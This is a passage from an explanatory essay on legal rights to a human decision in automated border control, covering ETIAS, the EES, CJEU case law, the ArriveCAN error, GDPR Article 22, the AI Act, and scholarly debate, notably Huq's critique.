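Once ETIAS opens, a missing exit record could cause problems before the traveller reaches the airport. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, which created the permit, software will compare every application with several EU databases, data from the police agencies Europol and Interpol, and a special watchlist. One check is whether the EES lists the applicant as an overstayer, now or in the past.

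The software will also apply screening rules based on combinations of characteristics that officials have linked to security, illegal immigration or epidemic risks. The characteristics are age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A rule may not be based on age or sex alone, and may not use information that reveals a disability. It could still include being over 70 as one of several characteristics, although it is hard to think of a risk for which that would be useful.

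If there is no match, the system issues the permit without anyone looking at the application. If there is a match, known as a hit, staff at a central unit in Frontex check whether the data belong to the applicant. If the data belong to someone else with the same name, the system issues the permit. If they do belong to the applicant, or doubt remains, the national unit of the responsible country has to examine the application by hand.

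That unit's discretion depends on the type of hit. It must refuse the permit if the passport is listed as stolen or if the Schengen Information System, the EU's shared police and border database, contains an alert refusing the applicant entry. For an overstay recorded in the EES, it must assess the risk but can still approve the application. For a hit under a screening rule, the regulation forbids an automatic decision and requires an individual assessment. Refused applicants receive the reasons and may appeal in the country that refused them.

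A computer can grant a permit on its own, but only a person can refuse one, which favours the traveller. The process can still be difficult for less digitally skilled applicants. If the national unit asks for more documents, they have ten days to supply them, and because the request arrives electronically, they may depend on a relative to notice it.

### What the Court requires of a reviewer

The EU Court of Justice considered similar screening in June 2022, in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*. Under the directive at issue, airlines send booking data to special units in each country. Software compares the data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court upheld the directive, but only if it is interpreted strictly.

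According to the judgment, individual review in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing had been wrongly matched. This is good evidence that human review can correct a machine's errors when reviewers have the time and authority to disagree with it. It also shows how much harm a reviewer could do by simply confirming every match.

The Court therefore set requirements for the review. States must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match really points to a person who may be involved in such crimes and whether the software discriminates. The units must keep records so that others can check their work. When the human review and the automated result disagree, the authorities must give preference to the human review. The people affected must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that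 they can decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not show them the criteria during the administrative procedure.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria without human intervention. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, discusses a 2020 Dutch judgment that helps explain this concern. The judgment quotes an opinion that users of a self-learning system don't understand why it finds a link, so an authority that relies even partly on such a system cannot properly justify its decisions. Biber also argues that human intervention is needed because the source data may be incomplete or wrong. For example, if a traveller's exit is missing from the records, the software will get the wrong answer even if it counts the days correctly.

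The ruling interprets a directive on crime, so it does not directly bind a guard who is counting a visitor's days. But it rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to border checks and ETIAS. Lawyers will probably cite the ruling once disputes about ETIAS refusals reach the courts.

### ArriveCAN's wrong orders

In 2022, Canadian border officers reviewed travellers' cases and reached the right answer, but the ArriveCAN software sent out the wrong one, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023).

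ArriveCAN used travellers' vaccination details to work out whether they were exempt from a 14-day quarantine. The border agency released version 3.0 on 28 June 2022. On Apple devices, this version did not calculate whether a traveller was exempt if someone selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it. The answer stayed at its default value, "false".

Officers at the border used a separate program, which made its own assessment and correctly showed these travellers as vaccinated and exempt. It did not display ArriveCAN's result, and the officers let the travellers through without telling them to quarantine. An officer's review would have updated ArriveCAN only if the officer had changed something in the separate program. Nothing there needed changing, so ArriveCAN's result stayed the same.

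ArriveCAN then automatically instructed the travellers to quarantine and report on their health, or risk a fine of up to C$5,000. People who did not respond could get a call from the public health agency, whose staff had the same wrong data and believed it. About 10,200 people received these instructions, or 0.5% of submissions in the period.

The border agency identified the fault on 14 July, 16 days after the release, and fixed it by 20 July. The public health agency emailed the people affected on 26 July, four weeks after the release, and again on 4 August. In the meantime, helpline staff told callers to ignore the notifications and explain themselves when an enforcement officer rang. An anxious or less confident person might stay indoors for two weeks instead. There is no count of how many did, and the findings do not break down the people affected by age.

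The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the border agency had broken the country's Privacy Act by failing to take all reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. It criticised the testing before release, the human intervention and the slow correction. On human intervention, it set out three conditions for decisions that seriously affect someone:

- An identifiable official takes a positive step, such as signing a form, that makes the decision clear.
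- There is a record of the information on which the official relied.
- Only that step can trigger the consequences, so that the system's suggestion never takes effect by default.

As written, Article 14 of the Schengen Borders Code largely meets these conditions, because an official must give reasons on a form before a refusal takes effect. An unwritten ban like the one Michelle described meets none of them. The false overstay starts in a similar way to the Canadian error, because both systems count missing data against the traveller. ArriveCAN treated a missing calculation as a duty to quarantine, and the EES treats a missing exit record as a continuing stay.

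The border agency reasonably pointed out that it had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version and had issued 177 releases over two and a half years to keep up with changing emergency orders. It argued that nobody can find every error in advance. The Office accepted this, but replied that the agency had not shown that returning to a saved form was unusual or unforeseeable. The agency had also known of the risk since at least April 2022, when its contact page had a form for vaccinated people who received quarantine notices.

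An official assessment in 2021 rated ArriveCAN's impact at level 2 out of 4, partly because an officer would inspect a traveller's documents if the app could not recognise them. The assessment relied on officers to catch mistakes, but the software could send the notices without their agreement, so the planned human check made the system look safer than it was.

The Office recommended that the border agency correct the wrong entries. The agency refused in February 2023, saying that the quarantine rules had ended, that it no longer used the data and that it would delete them after two years anyway. The Office objected that other authorities might still rely on the data, for instance to issue fines. On 30 May 2023, the day the findings went to Parliament, the agency reported that it had corrected the data.

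## What the law says about a right to a human decision

Laws on the right to a human decision differ in what they let a person demand. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms of the right. A person with a right to contest can take a machine's decision to a human reviewer who has the final say. A person with a right to opt out can have a human decide in place of the machine. In the strictest form, the law bars machines from making certain decisions.

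The form of the right matters a good deal to an older traveller. To contest a decision, she has to realise that a machine made it, find out whom to ask, and make her case. She can opt out only if she knows about the choice before the machine starts. A ban protects her even if she has never heard of it. None of these rights entitles her to help with a kiosk.

| Form | What it could mean at a border | Rules that contain it |
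|---|---|---|
| Contest | An official reconsiders an automatic refusal of a permit | EU privacy law, for the automated decisions it allows; the UK's 2025 Act; Canada's directive; US government policy since 2025 |
| Opt out | An officer compares face and passport by eye | The 2022 US Blueprint; US border practice, for American citizens |
| Bar machines | Only an officer may refuse entry | EU privacy law's general rule; the UK's 2025 Act, for sensitive data; Canada's directive, for high-impact decisions; the Schengen Borders Code |

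### Article 22, clause by clause

The best-known right to a human decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article covers border authorities when they process travellers' data for the EES, and it protects a British visitor as much as a French resident. Its first paragraph gives people a right to avoid decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

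The leading interpretation is the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers call SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved. Although the article is worded as a "right", the Court treats it as the strictest of the three forms, a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

**"Decision"** has a broad meaning. The GDPR does not define the word, but under its preamble the term includes "a measure", and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is given as an example. The article does not limit the ban to decisions that evaluate the person. However, the preamble describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, such as her reliability or behaviour, so a government might argue that a machine which counts days does not make such a decision. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance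 of automated and algorithmic systems*, read the ban as covering automated decisions whether or not they involve a profile of the person.

The word "solely" causes the most trouble, because a state could try to escape the ban by having an employee click "confirm". Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, as Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers information besides the machine's result. A decision is therefore still solely automated if a guard has only a warning on a screen and must follow it.

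**Legal or similarly significant effects** are easy to establish when a traveller cannot enter a country, which the guidelines give as an example of a legal effect. Delays are harder to classify. Five minutes at a closed gate is a nuisance, but a traveller who misses a flight could lose several hundred euros and a week of her holiday.

The exceptions allow solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when she has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them. At passport control, only the last is likely to matter, because a traveller has no contract with the Spanish border police and can hardly consent freely to a check she must pass to get home.

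**The safeguards** depend on which exception applies. For contracts and consent, the GDPR requires at least a right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures", and Lazcoz and de Hert criticised the GDPR for not specifying these measures. A year later, the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide for the same three rights, and must also require measures to reduce errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination.

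Under Article 22, an EU law could therefore let a machine refuse people entry, as long as they could then get a person to reconsider. This exception replaces a ban on machine decisions with a right to contest them. An older traveller would be worse off, because she would have to object, probably from abroad, whereas under the ban the state had to provide a human without being asked.

Biometric data have extra protection. A solely automated decision that uses someone's face or fingerprints to identify them requires either their explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Border security would very likely count as such an interest, but the law must also be proportionate and protect travellers' rights.

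Lazcoz and de Hert cite another lawyer who compared Article 22 to Swiss cheese because of its large gaps. They also warn that its predecessor, Article 15 of a 1995 directive, was poorly understood, easily circumvented and rarely enforced. Article 22 has become more effective since they wrote, mainly because of the SCHUFA ruling.

### A credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held about her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions.

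The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, even though the bank acted on it afterwards, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases.

The Court reasoned partly that if only the bank's action counted as the decision, nobody would have to give the applicant the information to which the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but could argue that it had decided nothing, while the bank made the decision but generally could not explain the calculation.

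The case also shows how long enforcing this right can take. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the Court answered the legal question in December 2023. A traveller can also complain to a data protection authority, and the courts must fully review its decision. A complaint may eventually correct a border authority's practice, but it is little help to a traveller whose plane leaves in an hour.

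### When a guard follows the machine

SCHUFA is relevant at the border because guards often base their decisions on software output. Suppose the EES lists a visitor as an overstayer and guards refuse entry to nearly everyone on that list. A lawyer could argue that the listing, like the credit score in SCHUFA, is itself an automated decision, made before the traveller reaches the desk.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* supports this reading. It interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement did not help the banks, because the people involved followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a similar lesson on the day of the judgment, comparing credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions for others.

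A government could reasonably reply that the state is responsible for both the kiosk and the guard at passport control, so a traveller is less likely than OQ to find responsibility split between two organisations. The Schengen Borders Code also requires an individual decision with reasons, while a bank may refuse a loan without giving any. Finally, the Court relied on evidence of how banks used the scores. A traveller would need similar evidence about guards, and none appears to be public.

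Even if the EU published how often guards overrule a warning, it would be hard to tell whether they were really deciding. Suppose the software lists 100 travellers as overstayers at each of two border posts, and the guards at both posts refuse 97. At the first post, the software was wrong about three people, and the guards cleared all three. At the second, it was wrong about 20, and the guards cleared three and refused the other 17.

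Guards at both posts agreed with the software 97% of the time, but those at the first post corrected all of its errors, while those at the second corrected only 15%. A court that looked only at whether guards follow the machine "in almost all cases" would have to conclude that even the careful guards at the first post were merely approving its decisions. The test in the guidelines is better because it depends on what the guard could change and what else the guard considered. However, most of the evidence on those points is in the border authority's own files.

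EDPS (2025), a paper on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor, gives courts a reason to ask for that evidence. It finds that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic, and warns that relying on these assumptions can harm individuals.

Travellers may not know there is anything to challenge. Levitina points out that an organisation can put a person at the end of the process, conclude that Article 22 no longer applies, and tell people nothing about the software. Lazcoz and de Hert add that nobody has an individual right to learn about, or speak to, the person whose involvement takes the decision outside Article 22's ban. Visitors at a border desk are better off in that respect because they can see the guard.

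### Which border events qualify

| Event | Who or what decides | Does Article 22's ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A gate stays shut and a guard sees the traveller within minutes | Machine | Probably not, because the effect is too small |
| A gate stays shut and she misses her flight while queuing for a guard | Machine, then a long wait | Arguable |
| A guard refuses her entry | Guard | Only if the guard merely confirms the machine's result |
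| An official refuses her an ETIAS permit | Official in a national unit | Only if the official merely confirms the machine's result |
| An airline turns her away because its system finds no permit | Machine, if staff cannot change the answer | Arguable, but EU law authorises the check |
| The EES lists her as an overstayer | Software | Arguable, if guards nearly always act on the listing |

When a gate stays shut, the safeguard is usually working. The machine has sent the traveller to a guard, as Article 8b of the Schengen Borders Code requires, and has not refused entry. If the traveller then misses a flight because only one guard is on duty, most of that harm comes from the staffing. Article 22 of the GDPR gives the traveller a right to a human decision but sets no time limit for it at the border.

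Only officials may refuse entry or an ETIAS permit. This appears to guarantee a human decision, but it depends on whether the official examines the case. EU agencies run the central part of ETIAS under a separate data protection regulation, which has its own version of Article 22 of the GDPR. The preamble to a draft that member states discussed in May (Council of the EU, 2026) notes that the EU courts require the same interpretation of both regulations where they follow the same principles. A traveller should therefore not lose protection because her file moves from an EU agency to a national office.

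The airline's check may be the border check that comes closest to a fully automated decision. Once ETIAS opens, the airline will send the traveller's details to a central system and receive the answer "OK" or "NOT OK". The employee at the desk cannot change that answer, so under the guidelines her presence would not make the decision a human one.

There are two good objections to this argument. If the traveller never applied for a permit, the system has only reported that fact. And because EU law authorises the check, the exception applies if that law contains adequate safeguards. The argument is strongest for a traveller who has a valid permit that the system fails to find, because she will lose her trip unless a person can correct the error before the plane leaves.

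A Dutch case suggests that judges will consider how an automated answer affects a person in practice. Biber reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to be automated decisions, including fraud scores and the deactivation of drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Deactivation stops a driver from earning money, much as the lack of a boarding pass stops a passenger from travelling. The comparison is limited because the companies acted under contracts, not a border law.

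EU law authorises the automatic count of days used for the overstay list, so the dispute is likely to be about safeguards. The traveller's right to disprove an overstay with any credible evidence looks like a right to contest the decision, provided that an official considers the evidence. If officials in Portugal refused to look at Michelle's passport stamps, as she claims, they denied her the chance to express her point of view, which the Court treats as one of the minimum safeguards.

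### A proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq, the amendment would allow a solely automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

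Several member states also wanted to keep the prohibition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, sets out a compromise that keeps it and adds only a clarification about contracts, similar to the one the Commission wanted. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they cannot start talks with the European Parliament until it settles its own position. Article 22 has therefore not changed yet.

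The clarification would have little effect at passport control, which does not depend on a contract. It could matter earlier in the journey, when an airline or insurer uses software to accept or reject customers. The company would find it easier to argue that the automated decision was necessary, although customers would keep the right to ask for a person afterwards.

### The AI Act and its exemptions

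The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, recognise the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or override its output. The organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a trained guard who can override the system may still never do so, and Levitina argues that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR does enough to ensure the quality of human oversight.

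The Act also requires an authority that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people to tell them so. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and a person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right would help her contest the decision, but it does not oblige anybody to reconsider it.

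The main problem for older travellers is that the list of high-risk systems leaves out much of what they struggle with at the border.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| AI lie detector for questioning travellers | Yes |
| AI that assesses whether a traveller poses a security, migration or health risk | Yes |
| AI that helps officials examine visa, asylum or residence applications | Yes |
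| AI that identifies an unknown traveller by searching a database | Yes |
| AI that checks whether a passport is genuine | No, because travel-document checks are exempt |
| E-gate that compares a traveller with her own passport photo | Probably not |
| Software that counts days of stay by a fixed rule | Probably not, since it is unlikely to count as AI |

The iBorderCtrl project illustrates why lie detectors are on the list. Biber describes it as a three-year EU-funded project that combined automated deception detection with biometric checks, document checks and risk assessment. Border officers from Hungary, Latvia and Greece helped to evaluate it. Critics questioned its accuracy and its fairness to the people it assessed. An older traveller who is nervous, or who has a tremor or a stiff face after a stroke, would have particular reason to worry about such a system, though this is an inference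 that the project is not known to have tested.

E-gates are less clear-cut because two parts of the list could cover them. The part on biometrics exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, which is what a gate does when it compares a face with a passport. The part on borders covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people, and exempts only the verification of travel documents. Someone could argue that "recognise" includes what e-gates do. However, the Act defines verification and identification separately, so a court would probably keep the exemption. A kiosk that also searches a whole database for the traveller's face would be harder to exempt.

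There is a sensible case for treating one-to-one checks more leniently, because they reveal less about a person than a database search does and a traveller who fails one is usually referred to a guard. But because of the exemption, the Act's rules on testing and oversight do not cover the machines that older visitors are most likely to have trouble with. Their protection at an e-gate comes from the Schengen Borders Code and the GDPR.

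Even for high-risk systems, the main duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement, which member states confirmed on 13 May. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in the table's "yes" rows, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists biometrics among the areas with a new timetable. According to Digital Policy Alert, the duty to tell people about a high-risk system also has a new fixed date. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk list, so it will probably be of little use before the main duties apply.

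The EU's own databases may have even longer to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives AI components of large EU systems, including the EES and ETIAS, until the end of 2030 if they start operating before August 2027. Another clause requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them, but lets EU or national law waive this for border control if two checks would be disproportionate.

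### Britain: a narrower ban

When Carmen, the 79-year-old Spanish visitor, applies for a UK ETA, British data protection law covers her application. After leaving the EU, the UK kept Article 22's ban on significant decisions made solely by machine, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced that article. Companies and public bodies may now make most such decisions, as long as they tell the person, let them put their case, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

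A narrower ban still applies to sensitive data, which include faces and fingerprints used to identify someone. A solely automated decision based on such data requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal basis. The Home Office could probably meet that test for border checks. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

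If software alone refused Carmen an ETA, she could ask for a person to look at the case, which would be valuable because she has no right of appeal. If a Home Office caseworker refused it, the Act would give her no right to a second opinion, even if the caseworker was careless, because the protection covers only decisions made by machines. Her main alternative would be to apply for a visa, which costs more and takes longer.

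It is less clear whether the right to a human decision covers software that only sorts applications. Levitina mentions a Home Office system for sorting visa applications that used applicants' nationality as a risk factor. The ministry suspended it after critics accused it of "entrenched racism" for this reason. If a tool marks an application as risky and an official then decides, the ministry can say that a human made the decision. SCHUFA would help an applicant argue otherwise, but the EU Court delivered that judgment after Brexit, so British judges may consider it but do not have to follow it.

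### Canada: a human for the higher levels

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments must complete a questionnaire that rates an automated system's impact from level 1 to level 4 before using it for an administrative decision. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. Departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision.

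This design is efficient because it reserves officials' time for the decisions that can do the most damage, but the protection depends on a department's own prediction of that damage. The official assessment put ArriveCAN, the app that sent out mistaken quarantine orders, at level 2, where a machine may act alone. At level 3, the directive would have required a person to make the final decision before any such order took effect.

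The directive is also weaker than a statute in that it gives travellers no right they can enforce directly in court. It binds departments as government policy, and the Treasury Board can act against those that ignore it. A traveller could ask a court to review whether officials treated her fairly, and cite the directive in support. The directive excludes national security systems, so it may not cover some border screening.

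### The United States: who may decline the camera

In 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles for automated systems. One was that people should be able to opt out of these systems in favour of a human alternative where appropriate, and reach a person who can quickly fix problems. The Blueprint was non-binding guidance. In 2024 the White House budget office turned part of it into rules for federal agencies, which had to offer an opt-out from some AI systems where practicable.

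The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025. The new policy drops the general opt-out but keeps a form of the right to contest. When a federal agency uses AI as a main basis for a high-impact decision, it must give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". That qualifier gives agencies wide discretion, and the policy does not give individuals a right to sue.

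At the US border, the right to refuse face matching depends on citizenship. American citizens can decline the photograph and ask an officer to check their passport by hand, but most foreigners cannot. Under a regulation that took effect on 26 December 2025, the authorities may require all non-citizens to be photographed when they enter and leave. The regulation removed the photograph exemptions for children under 14 and people over 79.

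An American of 80 who does not want to be photographed can therefore still deal with an officer, while a British visitor of the same age has lost an exemption that she had a year earlier. The US government argues that it cannot reliably detect overstays or false identities if whole groups of visitors skip the facial comparison. That explains why it wants a record of each foreigner's departure, but it is a weaker reason for refusing an 80-year-old a manual check if the camera does not work for her. Officers can do manual checks, since they already do them for citizens who opt out.

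The opt-out is also limited. It changes how an officer confirms a citizen's identity, but does not remove her from the databases that the officer consults. Foreigners lose the choice about the camera, but an officer still decides after the photograph whether to admit them.

A foreigner whose ESTA application is refused can still get a human decision by applying for a visa, usually with an interview at a consulate. This can mean a long journey and a higher fee, and American law does not let courts review the ESTA refusal itself.

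### Is it becoming a human right?

A human right to a human decision would not depend on a traveller's passport or the border they reached. Shany argued in *From digital rights to international human rights* (December 2023) that such a right was well on its way to being recognised. Shany uses three tests to separate a human right from an ordinary legal one: everyone has it, nobody can lose it through their status or conduct, and states have a duty to protect it, including from private companies.

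The idea of a right to a human decision has spread widely. In 1978, France banned basing certain decisions solely on automated profiles, and a 1995 EU directive adopted a version of the rule. China's 2021 privacy law lets people reject decisions made only by a machine if those decisions significantly affect their interests. An African Union convention with a similar right entered into force for 15 states in June 2023. Some American states have put the right into consumer law, and Portugal, Spain and Italy have included it in non-binding charters of digital rights.

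Shany then notes that lawmakers justify the right by appealing to dignity, equality and fair procedure, which already underlie other human rights, and to worries about arbitrary decisions and the lack of anyone to hold responsible. (The next section assesses these reasons.) Shany concedes that lawmakers have seldom claimed broad international support for the right, but expects this to change as more countries adopt it.

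The survey is convincing evidence that many governments like the idea of a right to a human decision, but weaker evidence that they have accepted a common obligation, because their laws vary so much. Shany acknowledges that they differ in which decisions they cover, how much a human must do, and whether the right is a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. Even Article 22 is read in different ways. Shany calls it an opt-out rule with exceptions, in an essay published four days after the EU Court described it as a prohibition.

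A treaty text that states share may require little of them. For example, Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, protects a person from significant decisions based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A state could try to comply by letting a traveller type her objections into a text box. The treaty needed 38 ratifications to enter into force and had 31 when Shany wrote.

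A universal right is also hard to establish at borders, because states guard their power to decide which foreigners may enter. The American photograph rule gives US citizens a choice that it denies to visitors, which is hard to reconcile with a right that everyone has regardless of status. Shany suggests that a resolution of the UN Human Rights Council or General Assembly could recognise the right and define its contents. Such a resolution would carry political weight but would not by itself legally bind border guards.

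For now, ordinary legislation gives the firmest protection, and the EU's is the strongest among the systems described here. The 78-year-old British woman can insist that an official, not a kiosk, decide whether to refuse her entry to Spain, and she can challenge an official who only repeats what the screen shows. In Britain, Carmen has a statutory right to human intervention if software alone makes a significant decision about her ETA. In Canada and the United States, the general promises of human review are government instructions to its agencies, which a later government can change without passing a law.

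## Whether travellers should have a right to a human decision

EU law lets only an official refuse a visitor entry, while Britain, Canada and the United States promise narrower or weaker forms of human review. Whether every traveller should have a right to a human decision depends on what a person adds that better software could not. Legal scholars disagree sharply about this, partly over values and partly over how well officials perform, which psychologists have tested.

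### What a person might add

A border guard can consider facts that are missing from the database. The British woman whose 14 days in Spain appeared as 124 in the EES can explain that she was at home in July, and a guard can look at her proof. Some defenders of the right think a hearing matters even if it doesn't change the decision, because people need to explain themselves and lose self-respect when nobody lets them.

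A person can also give reasons that the traveller can answer. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), giving reasons respects the autonomy of the person affected. It also puts pressure on officials, who care about their reputation, their colleagues' approval and the trouble a later review might cause. A guard who has to write down why he refused a traveller has an incentive to check her boarding pass again. Software can also print a reason, but it has no reputation to lose. However, the paper also argues that the law requires reasons mainly to restrain human judgement, which suggests that human judgement has faults of its own.

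The argument from dignity is that a state should deal with the traveller herself and not only with her file. Shany reports that some lawmakers worry that automated decisions lack empathy and replace people with their "data shadows".

Discretion matters in unusual cases, such as when a woman arrives for her sister's funeral but has used up her permitted days. Software that only counts days cannot make an exception for her. *The Automated State* (2024) describes critics' fear of a "relentless" state that enforces every rule perfectly and leaves too little room for empathy.

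A human decision gives the traveller a particular guard to hold responsible and complain about. If a program refuses her, the border authority may blame the supplier, and the supplier may blame the data.

### Huq's case against a general right

The most thorough critique is *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) by the American law professor Aziz Huq, which examines four possible justifications for a general right and concludes that none supports it. Huq starts with a case that seems to support such a right. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake emerged only when one conscientious person checked.

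Huq points out that people are involved in every machine decision, since they design the software and choose its data. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person considers the individual case after the machine has classified it.

**Accuracy** is the first justification. Huq argues that the law entitles people only to a process that keeps errors acceptably rare across all cases, not to a correct decision in their own case. He finds that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, such as predicting who will reoffend on bail, so a concern for accuracy would favour the machine.

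Defenders of the right can reply that an average does little to help someone whose record is wrong, especially when only evidence from outside the database can reveal the error.

On **participation and reason-giving**, Huq doubts that taking part has much value in itself. A hurried official can be as hard to understand as an algorithm, and dealing with the official can be more humiliating, because the applicant has to reveal her weaknesses to a powerful stranger who may dislike her. Huq suggests that the wish for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which today's children may not share. A hope for mercy cannot support a right either, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

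Some travellers do prefer a machine, and the point about humiliation is a good reason not to force people to see a guard. But they could still be allowed to choose one. As for mercy, a traveller could have a right to ask someone to consider an exception without having a right to receive it.

Huq mainly argues that human review can create more errors than it corrects. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps widened too. He also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk-assessment tool's predictions less accurate by overriding them. Limiting appeals to people with an unfavourable result would not solve the problem, because some undeserving people would also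 appeal and win.

Whether human review would increase errors at a border depends on how many of the system's warnings are wrong. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer clears 80% of the travellers whom the EES wrongly lists as overstayers, but also 10% of the real overstayers.

| Wrongly listed, out of 1,000 | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 105 |
| 200 | 200 | 120 |
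| 833 | 833 | 183 |

With this reviewer, Huq is right if fewer than one warning in nine is wrong. The last row uses the proportion of wrong matches in the EU's screening of airline bookings, which was at least five in six. At that level, review is clearly worthwhile. Nobody has published the proportion of EES overstay warnings that are wrong.

The table also gives both kinds of error equal weight. Huq rightly says that wrongly clearing someone does harm, which in his bail example may be a violent crime. But admitting a pensioner who once overstayed by a week does far less harm than turning away one who never overstayed. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong admission, review is worthwhile when at least about one warning in 40 is wrong.

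Huq adds that new facts often cannot matter, because many rules specify in advance what counts. A driver's explanation does not change a speed limit, and the 90-day limit is a rule of the same kind. But the woman with the missing exit accepts the rule and disputes that she was in Spain in July. For errors like hers, Huq would improve the system instead of reviewing cases one by one. He accepts that some people will suffer a wrong decision in the meantime, just as criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions. Recording exits properly would help more people than any number of reviews, but it would not get this woman through the border today, and a wrongly convicted person can at least appeal to another court.

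The third justification is **individual treatment**, the view that the state should give reasons for its actions and judge people by their own conduct, not by statistics about people like them. Huq replies that states often act without giving reasons, that designers build reasons into software beforehand, and that human officials generalise too.

Huq concedes that, when blaming people for past conduct, only some kinds of evidence can support penalties that deter. He gives the example of a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone who has not seen the screen can reasonably bet that it is blue. A friend who walks past and looks has a different kind of evidence, because what she sees depends on the actual colour. Huq accepts that only the friend's kind can support such penalties, but he regards this as the state's concern and not a ground for an individual right.

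The example fits the overstay problem well. A missing exit record looks the same whether the woman flew home or stayed, so inferring an overstay from it is close to betting on what visitors usually do, while her boarding pass is evidence about her in particular. This is a good reason to require a person to look at the boarding pass before the state accuses her.

The last justification is the right's **effects on others**. Requiring a person to decide may slow an overactive state, counter blind trust in machines, limit the power of whoever owns the data, and let the law develop through unusual cases. Huq sympathises with these aims but thinks audits and institutional changes would serve them better than relying on scattered individuals to exercise a right.

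However, auditors can use individual complaints to decide where to look. The public learned about missing exits largely because travellers contacted Which? and the government of Gibraltar. Huq accepts that reviews of individual cases may help detect system-wide problems.

His tentative alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The machine would not rely on flawed training data, and it would meet industry performance standards and respect fair procedure, privacy and equality. This right would help older travellers if it set a maximum failure rate for fingerprint scanners in each age group. They would still need a person to turn to when a well-calibrated machine got their case wrong.

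### A better decision, or more human agency

In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's analysis and argues that the quality of the decision matters, not who makes it. Coglianese adds that people may come to demand machine decisions, particularly where officials give cases little attention or take years to decide them. The example given is eBay, which settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool. Customers who have used the tool are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

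This shows that people can be content with an automated process, but eBay's customers are a favourable group because they all managed to use a website and can shop elsewhere if they dislike the result. A visitor to Spain cannot choose another border authority. Coglianese also accepts that governments should test and audit these tools. Unless the results are broken down by age, a test would not show whether a border system decides better for older people.

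Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most firmly on human involvement when the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, transport and national security. Defenders of a right to a human decision can answer that a system that usually works well can still make serious errors, and that people need a remedy more when the error is more serious.

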